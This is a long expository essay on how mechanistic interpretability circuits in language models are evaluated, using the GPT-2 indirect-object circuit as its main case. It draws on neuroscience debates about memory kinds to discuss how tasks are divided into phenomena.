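Some of these assignments have better support than others. To test whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. In over 95 percent of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The label "S-inhibition", by contrast, describes an effect on other heads, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also did not have time for some checks on the duplicate-token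 and induction heads.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to design prompts meant to make the model fail. If the model finds the recipient by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model gave John a higher probability than Mary rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. An extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4 percent, so the added length was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

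### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it. They took the averages from control sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". These averages preserve the information that a name should come next but remove the information about which name occurs twice.

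Let *F*(*M*) be the full model's average logit difference, *F*(*C*) the circuit's, and *K* any set of heads within the circuit. *M*∖*K* and *C*∖*K* are the model and the circuit without those heads.

| Criterion | What has to hold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*) | They differ by 0.46 |
| Completeness | *F*(*C*∖*K*) is close to *F*(*M*∖*K*) for every *K* | They differ by up to 3.09 |
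| Minimality | For each head, there is some *K* such that removing the head from *C*∖*K* changes the score | Each head changes it by at least 1 percent of *F*(*M*) |

The circuit retained 87 percent of the model's performance, since *F*(*M*) was 3.56. Completeness is a stricter test than faithfulness, because a model might contain two separate circuits that can each perform the whole task. Either one alone would be perfectly faithful. But if a researcher had found only the first and removed its components from both her circuit and the model, her circuit would score zero and the model would still score 3.56.

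The indirect-object circuit passed when Wang and colleagues chose *K* at random or removed whole groups, but it failed badly when they searched for the most damaging sets. A simpler circuit of 13 heads differed from the full model by only 0.1. It would look slightly better by faithfulness alone, though it omits the backup and negative heads, which affect the answer.

Wang and colleagues also left all the neurons in place. When they removed the neurons in every layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 87 percent score therefore depends on both the 26 heads and the neurons, and the researchers did not explain what the neurons contribute.

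### How the scores changed

A circuit's score depends on how researchers calculate it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with several kinds of ablation. Removing connections instead of whole heads raised its score, and the version closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and some combinations of choices produced scores below zero.

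Even the choice to average before or after calculating percentages affects the score. Suppose the logit differences for two sentences are 4 and 0.1 in the full model, but 3.4 and 1.1 in the circuit. If we average the differences first, the circuit recovers 2.25 / 2.05, or about 110 percent. If we calculate each percentage first, we get 85 and 1,100 percent, which average to more than 590. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, and the circuit matched the model much better on average than on many individual sentences.

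They argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what researchers are explaining. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit must work this out to pass the test. Mean ablation supplies that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Researchers can therefore answer the objection that this choice is arbitrary by deciding which phenomenon they want to explain and choosing the ablation to fit it. This doesn't justify the large differences in results between individual sentences.

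The model's errors reveal another gap. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts and found 884 on which it preferred the wrong name. They also used a different faithfulness score,

(*m*_C − *m*_∅) / (*m*_M − *m*_∅),

where *m*_C, *m*_M and *m*_∅ are the average margins of the correct answer in the circuit, the full model and an empty circuit. Under mean ablation, the indirect-object circuit scored 0.956. It agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts that the model got right, but reproduced only 15.2 percent of the errors. Usually, then, the circuit gave the correct answer when the model did not.

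Zhang and colleagues recovered many of these errors by adding 63 more combinations of head and position to the circuit. On new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, and its agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a point. Random additions of the same structure never reproduced more than 41.3 percent of the errors.

The added heads carry information about the object, among other things. In sentences with phrases such as "gave a bone to", this information changes what the S-inhibition heads read and can lead the name movers to copy the wrong name. With the added heads, the circuit reproduced the model's errors on 137 prompts where it previously had not. When the researchers replaced the object information with information from a sentence about a snack, the circuit answered 107 of those prompts correctly. The original circuit was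 a reasonable account of how the model chooses the right name, but it left out influences that sometimes make the model choose the wrong one.

Reported figures for the model's accuracy on this task also vary. Wang and colleagues report that it preferred the correct name 99.3 percent of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of 79.7 percent. The figures probably differ because the first compares only two names, whereas the second requires the correct name to beat every other token.

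### Backups and counterweights

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers called the eight most influential "backup name movers". They suggested that the model learned this redundancy because of dropout, a common training technique that switches off random components.

Researchers can detect backup heads by ablating one part and then remeasuring the direct effects of the others, as Wang and colleagues did, or by ablating several parts together. Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment on mice preparing to move. After researchers briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its activity pattern quickly recovered. When they silenced the area on both sides, the pattern did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Either side could apparently maintain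 the plan and help restore it in the other.

Suppression can also create the appearance of backup. McDougall and colleagues later identified one of the negative name movers as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the logits of tokens that earlier components already predict. Suppose the name movers add 4 to the correct answer's logit, other heads add 2, and a suppressor subtracts half of the total, leaving 3. Removing the name movers leaves 1, so their contribution of 4 looks like 2, even though no other head has taken over their function.

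*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) tests for self-repair in this circuit by intervening on two of the name movers at seven strengths, instead of only switching them off. The suppressor in the example would respond in proportion to the intervention's strength, while a true backup might respond only once the name movers had largely failed.

### Putting the pieces back together

The faithfulness test uses the circuit's heads as trained, so it doesn't test the labels that describe what they do. If Wang and colleagues had mixed up all the labels in their table, the circuit would still have scored 87 percent. To test the labels, researchers need to build the phenomenon from the proposed operations, which is called recomposition.

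Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe an example of this. Chris Olah and colleagues studied how an image classifier uses a circuit with about 50,000 parameters in its first five layers to detect curves. They proposed that the network detects short edges, combines them into lines and early curves, and combines those into curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of an artificial version by hand, following this description. The two networks responded very similarly to the same images.

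Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning that a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. It is more demanding than a test of faithfulness, because the researchers couldn't rely on trained weights to perform steps they had not described. But a hand-built network could produce similar responses by a different method from the original network's, so the case for the curve circuit also depends on the original's weights and on experiments with its parts.

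Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed for neural networks, is a way to compare the inner steps as well as the results. Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by calculating *s* = *a* + *b* and then *s* + *c*, and that a certain group of neurons holds *s*.

1. Run the network on a base input, such as 1, 2, 3, and on a source input, such as 4, 5, 6.
2. Run the base input again, but replace the activations of the chosen neurons with those from the source.
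3. Make the same change in the algorithm. With *s* = 9 from the source and *c* = 3 from the base, it gives 12.
4. Check whether the network also gives 12.

This step is called an interchange intervention, and its result can distinguish between several hypotheses about the neurons.

| What the neurons hold | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| Only the first number | 9 |
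| The sum of the first two | 12 |
| The total | 15 |

Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (number of swaps with the same answer) / (number of swaps).

An accuracy of 1 for every variable means that the network responded to every tested swap as the algorithm predicts. The swaps test the location and the operation together, but the algorithm can reach this accuracy without accounting for everything else in the network.

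### Many circuits that fit

Several incompatible explanations can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways.

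They then started from algorithms instead of circuits. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect mappings of an algorithm's steps onto the network (interchange intervention accuracy of 1), with some for each algorithm.

Two interpretations can fit the same neurons, as in this simple network of our own. The first neuron computes *a* + *b* and the second computes 2 − *a* − *b*. Later neurons respond to the difference between these values, and the output is true when they are equal.

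| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | False |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | True |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | False |

If we count any value above 0.5 as "true", the first neuron detects that at least one input is on, and the second detects that they are not both on. The output is true when both conditions hold. If we raise the threshold to 1.5, the first neuron detects that both inputs are on, and the second detects that neither is. The output is true when neither condition holds. Both interpretations are correct for all four pairs of inputs, but they assign different operations to the neurons.

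Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings grew from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, but only up to four gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

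These counts overstate the number of real rivals. Two circuits that can each do the task may both be at work, so a complete explanation would include both. Other circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing, and a test for minimality would exclude the larger one. Neither point helps when one circuit has several interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

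They suggest that someone who wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that allows this, even if it isn't unique. For someone who wants to know which operations the network performs, they suggest stricter versions of causal abstraction, which would have to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving components out. They acknowledge that their networks are very small, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why. Choosing the parts raises a related problem, because the features that sparse autoencoders find are unstable.

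### Maps that fit anything

A match can also come from the map between a network and an algorithm rather than from the network's own computation. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They also trained flexible maps for the indirect-object task on language models with random weights. The maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, although these models could not do the task.

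Such a map can succeed by working like a codebook. If a random network produces different activations for every sentence, the map can learn which activations go with sentences that repeat "John". It can then imitate a change in the algorithm by setting whatever activations lead to the desired output. The match is perfect, but the information that researchers thought they had found in the network is in the map.

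Researchers usually guard against this by allowing only linear maps, which represent variables as directions in activation space. This is sensible if networks store information that way, but a linear map can miss information stored differently. Sutter and colleagues argue that once researchers give up linearity, they have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. In practice, researchers can check a result by fitting the same kind of map to a randomly initialized network. If the map does equally well there, its success is little evidence of what the trained network learned.

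Interventions on a subset of directions carry a related risk. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that such interventions can activate dormant pathways, which affect the output during the experiment but not in normal use. Méloux and colleagues report that defenders of the method replied, in part, that its explanations still allow prediction and control. That is a good reply if control is the goal, but it doesn't show that the network normally uses those pathways.

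### The cost of an exact search

If a test doesn't settle which circuit is right, researchers can't compare all the candidates, because even a small model has far too many. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, so a full test of its completeness would involve 2²⁶ sets of heads, or about 67 million. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which can form about 2 × 10⁴³ circuits, even without distinguishing between positions in the text.

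In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied many versions of the search for circuits in simple feedforward networks. For many of these versions, under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can find exact answers in a reasonable time for every large network, even if it avoids checking candidate circuits one by one. Some versions remain hard even when an approximate answer would do.

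These results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have regularities that make the search easier, and Adolfi and colleagues also found more modest questions that can be answered efficiently. Researchers already use shortcuts such as ACDC, a method that tests connections one at a time and discards each one whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold.

ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests connections. If two connections do the same job, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first, because the other still works, and then has to keep the second. Reversing the order would reverse which one it keeps. Either circuit might be faithful, but neither would show that the network had a backup. The shortcut can find a useful candidate quickly, but finding one is not evidence that there are no others.

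### Combining several kinds of evidence

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should coordinate different strategies, as biologists do, instead of expecting one method to provide an explanation. Olah and colleagues studied curves in steps, and each later step tested an assumption that an earlier one had left open. They first generated images that strongly activated each neuron and sorted the neurons into families. Then they traced the connections between families. They looked at responses to natural photographs and used artificial images to rule out that the neurons detected only particular curved objects. They made the hand-built network last.

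The other example shows why finding the right part is useful. The image classifier CLIP mistook an apple for a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as important would not explain the error. Researchers found neurons that responded both to pictures of things and to their written names, which explained why a label could have the same effect as the object.

Kästner and Crook claim that coordinated research can explain how AI systems work as a whole. Their cases don't establish this, since one covers curve detection in early layers and the other a single kind of error. They admit that the work takes a lot of time and expertise, but argue that findings may transfer between models and that the effort may be justified where failures would be dangerous.

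Hu and colleagues propose a way to move from one kind of evidence to the next. Researchers should treat the choice of part as a hypothesis and ask how far a result depends on the measurement, whether the network uses the information they have found, and what operation a part performs. They should then ask how the operations depend on one another and which findings hold under other conditions. Researchers don't have to address all of these questions in one study, and they can return to them in any order.

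The indirect-object circuit shows why the questions need separate answers. Patching showed that the S-inhibition heads affect the choice of name, the altered sentences showed what information those heads carry, and path patching showed which heads receive it. None of these tests showed whether the circuit would reproduce the model's errors or whether another model would do the task the same way. Hu and colleagues don't specify how much evidence each step requires, so their proposal is more useful for finding a missing inference than for settling a dispute between two well-tested circuits.

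They also cite studies in which an algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the heads that carried it out changed. A claim about a particular head may then fail in another model even though the description of the operations still holds.

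## Revising the list of phenomena after looking inside

Researchers classify phenomena before they look for mechanisms, but what they find inside a system can give them a reason to revise the classification. Brain imaging gave researchers reason to reclassify the types of memory, and interpretability researchers are starting to find reasons to reclassify the tasks they use to study language models.

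### Memory types with shared parts

In 1999, Henry Roediger, Randy Buckner and Kathleen McDermott argued for a common pool of operations instead of separate memory systems, based partly on brain imaging. Bechtel describes the results they cited, from tasks in which people complete a word from its first letters.

| Task | Memory system it supposedly uses | Active areas |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the word | Semantic | Visual cortex and several frontal and motor areas |
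| Complete a word seen earlier, without trying to remember it | Implicit (priming) | The same areas, with less activity in visual cortex |
| Complete it with a word remembered from the earlier list | Episodic | The same areas, plus medial parietal and right anterior prefrontal cortex |

Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because anyone who reads letters and produces a word will use visual and motor areas, whatever kind of memory supplies the word. The separate-systems view requires only that some areas differ, and two do in the last row. The middle row is harder to reconcile with that view. If priming had its own system, one might expect an extra area to become active, but the effect appeared as less activity in an area that people use for the task anyway.

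Findings also conflicted with attempts to assign each type of memory to its own brain area. In 1994 Tulving and colleagues, who used verbal materials, linked the left prefrontal cortex with encoding episodic memories and the right with retrieving them. But when Brewer and colleagues used pictures in 1998, encoding activated the right side. That same year, Squire and Zola reported that damage to the left side impaired retrieval when people had to remember how they had learned something. A 1999 study seemed to support a different division, in which the left side retrieves facts and the right side retrieves events. Rajah and McIntosh reanalyzed its data in 2005 by modeling how activity in different areas rose and fell together, and found no support for two distinct networks.

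The distinction between short-term and long-term memory seemed safer, because patients had lost each without the other. Researchers associated long-term memory for events with the medial temporal lobe and short-term memory for speech sounds with the perisylvian region, around a deep groove on the side of the brain. In 2005 Charan Ranganath and Robert Blumenfeld argued that the full range of findings undermined this division. In both monkeys and people, medial temporal areas also take part in short-term tasks if the material is complex and new. The perisylvian region also takes part in long-term tasks that require processing the sounds of words.

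| Material | Remembered for seconds | Remembered for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | Perisylvian region | Perisylvian region |
| Complex, new material | Medial temporal lobe | Medial temporal lobe |

The table simplifies their findings, but it suggests that earlier comparisons had changed the material along with the delay. If the material matters more, a person with medial temporal damage might repeat a phone number easily but fail to recognize an unfamiliar, complicated picture seconds after seeing it. The old division gives no reason to expect that failure. But activity in a brain area doesn't show that a task depends on it, so this prediction needs testing in patients with this damage, not only with brain scans.

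Even the boundary between memory and language became less clear. In one linguistic task, people hear a noun and say a verb that goes with it, such as "eat" for "cake". The task activated a part of the left prefrontal cortex very close to the areas for retrieving facts and encoding events. Tulving and colleagues responded that saying the verb should also count as encoding an event. John Gabrieli, Russell Poldrack and John Desmond instead concluded in 1998 that the region, which they called "a crossroads between meaning in language and memory", may perform the same operations in language and in several types of memory. Their proposal is better, because Tulving's response preserves the match between a type of memory and a brain area only by broadening that type to include a language task.

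Buckner and Schacter's account of remembering as reconstruction goes further, since it explains remembering in terms of attention and the areas that first processed an experience. Bechtel observes that this seems to leave memory without a mechanism of its own. But it would also let memory researchers use what physiologists have learned about vision by recording from single cells in animals. Researchers might also have to revise the account of vision, because areas that help people remember do more than process what they are currently seeing.

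Remembering still belongs on the list of phenomena. People speak and breathe with the same lungs, but speaking differs from breathing because the lungs work with other parts in a different order. Shared brain areas are a reason to doubt that two types of memory have separate systems, but they are not enough to show that the types are one phenomenon.

### What animal heat turned out to be

Researchers sometimes revise their idea of what a phenomenon is, not just where its boundaries lie. Bechtel and Richardson call this "reconstituting the phenomenon", and Herschbach and Bechtel illustrate it with research on animal heat. Biologists tried to explain animal heat for over a century, and for much of that time they assumed that it was a source of energy for the body. They discovered many of the operations of metabolism, which showed that heat is a waste product. Once energy has become heat, an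 organism can no longer use it to do work, and only energy captured in chemical bonds, such as those of the molecule ATP, remains available.

Biologists had been asking how an animal produces heat as a resource. Although animals were as warm as before, biologists now had to ask how an animal captures some energy before losing the rest as heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that people's interests lead them to a phenomenon, but they can be objectively wrong about what that phenomenon is.

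Researchers can also revise a phenomenon without looking inside the system. Herschbach and Bechtel see reason to redraw categories when instances of one category vary greatly, as episodes of fear do, or when there is great regularity across several categories. They don't conclude that psychologists should abandon words like "fear" if no brain mechanism corresponds to them. People use such words to understand themselves and coordinate with others, and psychologists need to explain how this use affects behavior.

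### Lumping and splitting

Philosophers have tried to state a rule for such revisions. Researchers should lump two supposed phenomena together if they have the same kind of mechanism, and split one supposed phenomenon if it has two kinds. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, give the example of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to slight movements that questioners made when he reached the right answer. His correct answers alone would group him with people who can add, but the rule separates him from them because he produced those answers in a different way.

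By this rule, memory may not be a single kind of thing. Patricia Churchland once wondered whether looking for the neural basis of memory was like looking for a principle that unites amethysts, diamonds, amber and pearls, which are all jewels but are not covered by any one theory of minerals. Michaelian, in *Is memory a natural kind?*, argues that memory is like this. He counts two memory systems as the same kind only if they share a task, a procedure for performing it and a physical implementation of that procedure. He groups episodic and semantic memory together because both make past information available again through similar processes of encoding, storage and retrieval. He excludes priming and conditioning because they change how a person responds without storing a record for later retrieval. If he is right, psychologists should not expect a general theory of memory, and a discovery about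 how people remember weddings may not apply at all to how they learn to ride a bicycle.

Michaelian's test depends on how general a description is allowed to be. "Changes behavior as a result of experience" covers every type of memory, while a sufficiently detailed description would separate episodic from semantic memory. He asks for a "natural" description, but researchers who disagree about the kinds will probably also disagree about which descriptions are natural.

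Lumping can also go too far. NAD, a molecule central to metabolism, affects the daily rhythms that biologists attribute to a different mechanism. Herschbach and Bechtel warn that if a shared component or a causal link were enough to merge two mechanisms, biologists would soon have only one mechanism, the whole organism, and one phenomenon for it to explain. They recommend keeping mechanisms separate when each is coherent enough to study as a unit, even if they affect each other. This is sensible, but researchers must still judge how much coherence is enough.

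The rule may also be unrealistic for the brain. Viola, in *Carving Mind at Brain's Joints*, traces the idea that each mental category has one matching brain structure back to phrenology. He discusses two ways to give it up. Researchers can accept that many categories correspond to many structures, or they can revise their lists of categories and structures until the two match better.

### The cycle of kinds

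In 2009, Craver objected that the rule assumes researchers can already tell when two mechanisms are of the same kind. He and his coauthors later divided this difficulty into three problems.

They call the first the operationalization problem, which is how researchers can know that a task measures the capacity they think it measures. In the stop-signal task, people press a key when they see, say, a face, unless they get a signal not to. In the Simon task, people may have to press a button on the left in response to something on the right. Psychologists use both tasks to study how people hold back a response, but the Simon task might also measure how people choose between responses. Better agreement between the scores would help only if the tasks measured the same thing. An obvious remedy is to check whether both tasks engage the same mechanism.

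This remedy leads to the abstraction problem, since two mechanisms can be alike in outline and different in detail. Suppose expectations help people see a shape in a noisy picture. The brain could suppress signals that match the expectation, so that only the surprising part goes forward, or it could strengthen the signals that match. Someone interested in how expectation improves perception could lump these mechanisms together, but someone predicting the activity of cells in the visual cortex would have to split them. No two brains are the same atom for atom, so any lumping ignores some differences.

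Researchers also have to decide where a mechanism ends, which is called the boundary problem. An electromagnet doesn't attract iron without a power source, but the power source can be counted as part of the magnet or as a background condition. Where researchers draw the boundary can make two mechanisms look more or less alike. Neuroscientists usually decide what belongs to a mechanism by comparing brain activity during a task with activity in a control condition, and they have to choose both the task and the control.

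Francken and colleagues describe a "cycle of kinds". Researchers compare mechanisms to find out whether two tasks measure the same capacity. But they have to decide which details and components are relevant to the comparison, and that depends on the capacity they want to explain.

Researchers can avoid a vicious circle by revising the question they started with. One experiment, with lines and shapes, had suggested that expectations suppress matching signals, while a study of illusory contours favored the view that expectations strengthen them. In 2012, Kok and colleagues ran a third experiment, in which sounds led people to expect particular striped patterns, and it also favored strengthening. The description of the phenomenon guided the search for a mechanism, and the new task then helped researchers choose between possible mechanisms. In the study of temperature, the feeling of warmth similarly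 led to instruments that could correct that feeling.

This answers the charge of circularity but doesn't guarantee progress. Researchers could settle on a consistent scheme of tasks, capacities and mechanisms that is still worse than one nobody has thought of, as Francken and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore helps to test a new division on behavior that wasn't used to draw it. If researchers split a capacity in two because of a difference in the brain, they should also learn something new from the split about when people succeed and fail. The same should hold when they divide up a language model's tasks.

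### One circuit for two mechanisms

Interpretability researchers usually choose a task, write prompts for it and search for one circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out that this procedure could not return two mechanisms even if the model used two. Common search methods estimate how much each connection matters on each prompt, average the estimates across prompts, and keep the connections with the highest averages.

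An invented example with three connections shows what averaging can hide. Half the prompts are sums, and half ask what is in a box.

| Connection | Importance on sums | Importance on boxes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the researcher keeps the top two connections, she gets A and B, which together may handle every prompt. Her circuit will look faithful even though A handles the sums and B handles the boxes. If only 5 percent of the prompts were about boxes, B's average would be 0.13. She would then keep C instead of B and lose the mechanism for boxes, but her overall score would fall only slightly.

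Rai and colleagues created such mixtures on purpose, using GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their tasks included addition and entity binding, which requires keeping track of what goes with what. For example, a model reads which box holds a key and which holds a rose, then has to name the contents of one of them. They kept 5 percent of a model's connections in each circuit and measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches an empty circuit. These are the results for Llama.

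| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works for the other task, so the two tasks apparently depend on different mechanisms. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Someone who looked only at the mixed circuit's scores could easily believe that one mechanism handles both tasks.

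The connections show that she had not. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28 percent also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent in neither. Across all the mixtures, models and search methods they tried, between 88 and 99 percent of a mixed circuit came from the single-task circuits.

These percentages also suggest that counting shared connections is a poor way to decide whether two circuits are the same mechanism. The circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains only 43 percent of the addition circuit's connections (28 + 15), yet it does addition equally well. More than half of the addition circuit's connections must therefore be dispensable or replaceable.

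### Different mechanisms within one task

Addition and entity binding are clearly separate phenomena, so it matters more whether ordinary tasks are also mixtures. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. For example, the indirect-object task had versions with two people and with three. They found a circuit for each variant using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a failure to transfer if the circuit scored worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

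| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the 136 comparisons, though this figure mostly describes entity binding, which supplied 101 of them. In most of the remaining comparisons only one circuit transferred, which need not mean that there are two mechanisms. For example, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the circuit found on sums of two did not work for sums of three. The model may add three numbers using everything it uses to add two, plus some additional components.

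The seven comparisons in which neither circuit transferred are much better evidence of different mechanisms, but even these have another possible explanation. Other researchers have found that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task. The search might therefore find a circuit that works only for three-person sentences when the model also has one that works for both kinds. Rai and colleagues estimated the noise by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't address this possibility. To test it, one could find circuits on several fresh sets of prompts from the same variant and check how well those circuits transfer to one another.

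Entity binding also raises the abstraction problem in a form that one can measure. In Qwen, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth. The similarity between circuits declined steadily as the positions got further apart. Rai and colleagues measured it as

J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit).

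It was between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighboring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth. The ends of the list look like two kinds, but these numbers show no clear boundary between them. A researcher could count one mechanism that changes with position, two mechanisms with a vague border, or eight mechanisms.

Comparing parts can also lead to a different list of phenomena than comparing operations. Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2025 that models that handle both images and text use largely separate circuits to answer questions about each, although the circuits do relatively similar things. Someone deciding which components to repair should treat these as two phenomena, but someone predicting what kind of errors to expect might reasonably treat them as one.

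### Sorting prompts instead of tasks

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by what happens inside the model, rather than by the labels people give to tasks, before searching for circuits.

1. For each prompt, estimate how much every connection contributes to the answer.
2. Keep a record of the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 percent of the total contribution.
3. Compress these records, which can cover about a million connections, to 20 numbers per prompt.
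4. Divide the prompts into clusters with similar numbers.
5. Find a circuit for each cluster in the usual way.

Researchers gave GPT-2 small an unlabeled mixture of indirect-object sentences and repeated sequences. Their method grouped the prompts into seven clusters, none of which contained both tasks. Circuits from the sequence clusters were faithful on sequences and scored near zero on almost all the sentences, while circuits from the sentence clusters did the opposite. When the researchers divided the prompts at random, every circuit worked on both tasks, so dividing the data does not by itself explain the pattern.

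The results within a single task are less clear. Rai and colleagues first clustered prompts from the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. All the indirect-object prompts and 87 to 99 percent of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant. Circuits from the clusters divided the variants clearly in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth, but circuits from random groups also divided the variants in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters did not consistently do better than random groups. The researchers also set the number of clusters to match the number of variants, which someone with an unfamiliar dataset could not do.

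Clustering can separate prompts only if each prompt relies mostly on one mechanism. Work that Rai and colleagues cite suggests that prompts often rely on several. Chughtai and colleagues found in 2024 that models recall facts by adding contributions from several independent mechanisms, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in 2025 that models bind entities using three interacting mechanisms. If all three binding mechanisms contribute to every answer in different proportions, the prompts will form a continuum, much as the circuits for different positions do, and sorting the prompts into groups would be the wrong way to divide the mechanism.

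Knowing a prompt's new group, and not just its task label, makes it possible to predict which circuit will reproduce the model's answer. But nobody has yet shown that the groups also predict which prompts the model will get wrong, or how it will respond to a new kind of prompt. Rai and colleagues accordingly call the groups hypotheses about mechanisms. An informative test would be to find prompts that look like one variant but fall in another variant's group, and check which variant's errors they share.

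### Longer reasoning or different reasoning

A measurement can also create a division that isn't there. Language models trained to reason write more steps on harder problems, and researchers would like to know whether they are doing more of the same thing or something different. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, treated a model's activations as a path that moves as it writes. They measured the directness of the path as

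directness = (distance from start to finish) / (length of the path).

When Gjølbye and colleagues corrected for path length, harder problems generally went with more direct paths. Without the correction, harder problems had seemed to produce less direct paths, but longer paths are less direct even if nothing else changes. A path of *N* random steps ends roughly √*N* steps from where it began, so its directness is about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. The researchers compared six reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training. The table gives the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness.

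| Problems | Reasoning models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logical satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Only programming clearly separates the two groups. These results don't justify a general distinction between longer and different reasoning, and they don't show which operations make a path more direct. Where the correlation was stronger, the models' written reasoning changed strategy and expressed uncertainty more often. Both patterns can be noticed by reading the text, so the division has yet to predict anything that reading wouldn't show.

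### Two things called in-context learning

"In-context learning" means a language model's use of its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers have measured it in two ways. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues subtracted the model's loss at the 50th token of a text from its loss at the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. After an early stage of training the difference was about −0.4, so the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th (exp(0.4) ≈ 1.5). The score improved abruptly in the same period that induction heads formed.

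Other researchers give the model a few solved examples and count how often it solves a new one. A model might see "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" and have to answer "late". Copying is little help here, because "late" isn't in the prompt. In 2023 Todd and colleagues found heads whose outputs carry information about which task the examples illustrate. If researchers add the combined output of these heads, called a function vector, to the activations on a prompt with no examples, the model will often perform the task.

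Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ablated each kind and measured how accurately the models answered prompts with solved examples. Accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Because the two kinds overlap, Yin and Steinhardt also ablated only induction heads that did not score highly as function-vector heads, and this reduced accuracy much less. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads earlier in training.

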